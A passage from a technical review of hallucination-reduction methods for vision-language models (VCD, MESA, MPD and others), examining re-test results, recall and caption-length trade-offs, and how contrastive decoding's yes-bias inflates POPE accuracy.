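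The averages over all six categories are more informative. No method raised the average on more than one of the three models. CEI cut InstructBLIP's average from 32.0% to 28.3%, which removed about half of its margin over guessing, and VCD cut it to 28.5%. AFTER stayed within about one percentage point of the baseline on all three models. Some methods clearly harmed some models, but most changes were small and went in both directions.

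The three models date from 2023 and early 2024, and newer ones may respond differently. Fazli and colleagues ran each method with its published settings, even on models those settings had not been tuned for. An ordinary user would do the same, but the results may understate what the methods can do. The unmodified models used greedy decoding, while AGLA's code draws words at random by default for some models. That could explain why AGLA raised CHAIRs on LLaVA-1.5 when it was designed to lower it.

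The re-test also has no separate score for counting. Two of its published examples from MMStar are counting questions that the unmodified model answered correctly and the modified ones got wrong, but the team chose them to illustrate failures. The AFTER paper gives MME count scores for three models. LLaVA-1.5's score rose from 158.3 to 163.3, which one corrected answer could produce. InstructBLIP's rose from 60 to 70. Shikra's rose from 66.7 to 116.7, which requires at least ten more correct answers out of 60. Shikra started below the 75 points expected from guessing, so part of its gain may come from a more even mix of yes and no answers.

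### MESA: separating hallucination from caption length

Other 2026 papers accept that earlier methods had side effects and claim to avoid them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction*, first looked at how VTI shortens captions. They gave the model the same text with and without VTI and, at each step, compared the score of the end-of-text token with that of the best alternative. VTI consistently narrowed the gap, so the model was more likely to stop. Nullu, the projection method, made rare words more frequent but did not shorten captions. Zhang and colleagues blame the random masking or noise used to compute steering vectors, because this masking or noise changes much more than the model's tendency to hallucinate.

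Their own method, MESA, replaces the random noise with a learned change to the visual tokens. A small network produces this change. It is trained to make the model's most probable next words match what they would be if the image were blurred, masked, scrambled or missing, while preserving the probabilities among the less probable words. The steering vector is the first principal direction of the difference between the activations without and with this change.

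MESA reduced LLaVA-1.5's CHAIRs from 48.8% to 31.0%, while recall fell from 77.7% to 75.8% and average length from 98.7 to 93.5 tokens. It reduced Qwen-VL's CHAIRs from 38.7% to 29.0% with no loss of recall. On AMBER, it reduced LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate from 36.4% to 27.4%, while Cover fell only from 50.9% to 50.4%. The small changes in recall and Cover mostly answer the objection that captions contain fewer errors only because they make fewer claims. Length alone is a poor guide to how much information a caption contains, since VTI's captions on LLaVA-1.5 were 13 tokens shorter than MESA's but their recall was only 0.7 points lower.

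MESA can still reduce recall. Recall dropped significantly when the strength rose from 1.4 to 1.6, and Zhang and colleagues apparently chose 1.4 by looking at CHAIR, the benchmark on which they report the result. When the model sampled its words at a lower temperature instead of decoding greedily, MESA reduced recall by 4.2 points. The explanation for MESA's effect is also less certain than the effect itself. A vector trained with only the second aim, which contains nothing about hallucination, still lowered CHAIRs from 48.8% to 41.6%, with about the same loss of recall and length as the full method.

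MESA's tests don't include anything like MMStar, and its POPE results are hard to use. It reports 85.5% accuracy and 88.8% F1 for the unmodified LLaVA-1.5 on the COCO random set, but the highest F1 possible with that accuracy on a balanced set is 87.4%.

### MPD and the 97.4%

Zhu, Fang and colleagues (2026) propose MPD in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models without Performance Degradation*. The method edits the model's weights once, so it adds no computation when the model runs. They collected activations for accurate and hallucinated descriptions of the same images. They then removed the main directions of the accurate activations from the hallucinated ones and treated the remainder as the hallucination component. Finally, they selected the 6,000 rows of weights most similar to this component and projected the component out of those rows. Leaving the other weights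 unchanged is meant to protect the model's general ability.

According to the abstract, MPD keeps 97.4% of general generative capability, as measured on LLaVA-Bench and MME, but the paper never shows how this figure was calculated. LLaVA-1.5's LLaVA-Bench scores rose with MPD, from 5.59 to 6.39 for accuracy and from 4.72 to 5.52 for detail, so they can't be the source. The figure does match the change in LLaVA-1.5's BLEU score, which measures how closely a caption's wording resembles captions written by people. BLEU fell from 15.72 to 15.31, and 15.31/15.72 = 97.4%. If that is the source, the figure is weak evidence of how many objects the captions mention or whether the model can still reason about an image.

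LLaVA-1.5's CHAIRs fell from 20.4% to 12.8%, but this result also doesn't show whether the model made fewer errors or just fewer claims, because Zhu and colleagues limited captions to 64 tokens and did not report recall. AMBER measures both hallucination and how many of the image's objects are mentioned (Cover), and LLaVA-1.5 improved only slightly on it. Its hallucination rate fell from 26.4% to 25.1%, and its Cover rose from 50.5% to 51.2%. MiniGPT-4's hallucination rate fell much more, from 69.2% to 45.7%, while its Cover dropped by 2 points.

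Unlike MESA, MPD has been tested on some wider abilities. With MPD, LLaVA-1.5 gained 0.8 points on MMMU, a set of university-level questions, and 0.9 on a set of mathematical ones. But LLaVA-1.5's average rating on MMHal-Bench fell from 2.26 to 1.57 out of 6, although the paper describes MPD's ratings as the highest for every model. The HallusionBench scores for the edited mPLUG-Owl2 are also identical to those for the edited MiniGPT-4, which looks like a copying error. The claim that MPD has no drawbacks therefore needs an independent test.

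### Contrastive decoding and the yes/no balance

VCD and M3ID raised CHAIRs on all three models in the re-test. Yin and colleagues had already found this for VCD on LLaVA-1.5 in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, where CHAIRs rose from 21.6% to 25.4%. They also explained how a method that makes captions worse can still improve POPE scores.

VCD's distorted image is a noisy copy, meant to bring out hallucinations that VCD could then subtract. But it mostly made LLaVA-1.5 answer no, and subtracting a tendency towards no pushes the final answer towards yes. On POPE's random COCO set, where the model answered yes too rarely (39.2% of the time), VCD raised the yes-rate to 46.4% and accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6%. On the adversarial GQA set, where the model already answered yes 54.0% of the time, VCD raised the yes-rate to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%. By the formulas from the POPE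 section, d′ on the COCO set fell from about 2.7 to 2.5, so the model became slightly worse at telling present objects from absent ones even though its accuracy rose.

To test this explanation, the team built two sham methods. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt, and the other changes the answer to yes whenever the probabilities of yes and no are close. On the same COCO set, the first reached 87.6% and the second 89.6%, higher than VCD.

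A second effect appears when the model draws its answers at random. Contrastive decoding normally filters out any word whose probability is below some fraction of the most probable word's. In the team's example, the model gives "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. With a fraction of 0.1, the cut-off is 9.1%, so the filter excludes "yes" and the model always answers "no". This filter alone, without the contrast, raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on the adversarial GQA set from 75.1% to 76.3%, compared with 76.4% for full VCD.

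*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* extends the criticism to free-form text. At every layer, the shift caused by the contrast was unrelated to whether an object was hallucinated, even where a linear probe could detect whether the object was present.

In *CONCOR*, Chen and colleagues confirm the shift towards yes for VCD, but not for AvisC, which builds its contrast from selected visual tokens. AvisC raised the share of present objects that got a yes from 74.4% to 76.0% and lowered the share of absent ones from 8.1% to 7.0%, which a change of threshold alone can't do. They class SID, another method that contrasts selected tokens, with VCD because it increased both shares. But d′ rose from 2.05 to 2.13 with SID, compared with a rise to 2.18 with AvisC and a fall to 1.99 with VCD, so SID seems to combine a shift in threshold with a small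 real improvement.

*CONCOR* uses 2,000 questions with five named objects as options, so that a model's tendency to favor yes or no doesn't affect the comparison. For each object, it subtracts the model's score with the altered input from its score with the ordinary input. A method helps if this difference is larger for objects that are present than for those that are absent. Some methods passed this test consistently, while others made strong corrections that were often in the wrong direction. Increasing the strength of the contrast helped some methods and harmed others.
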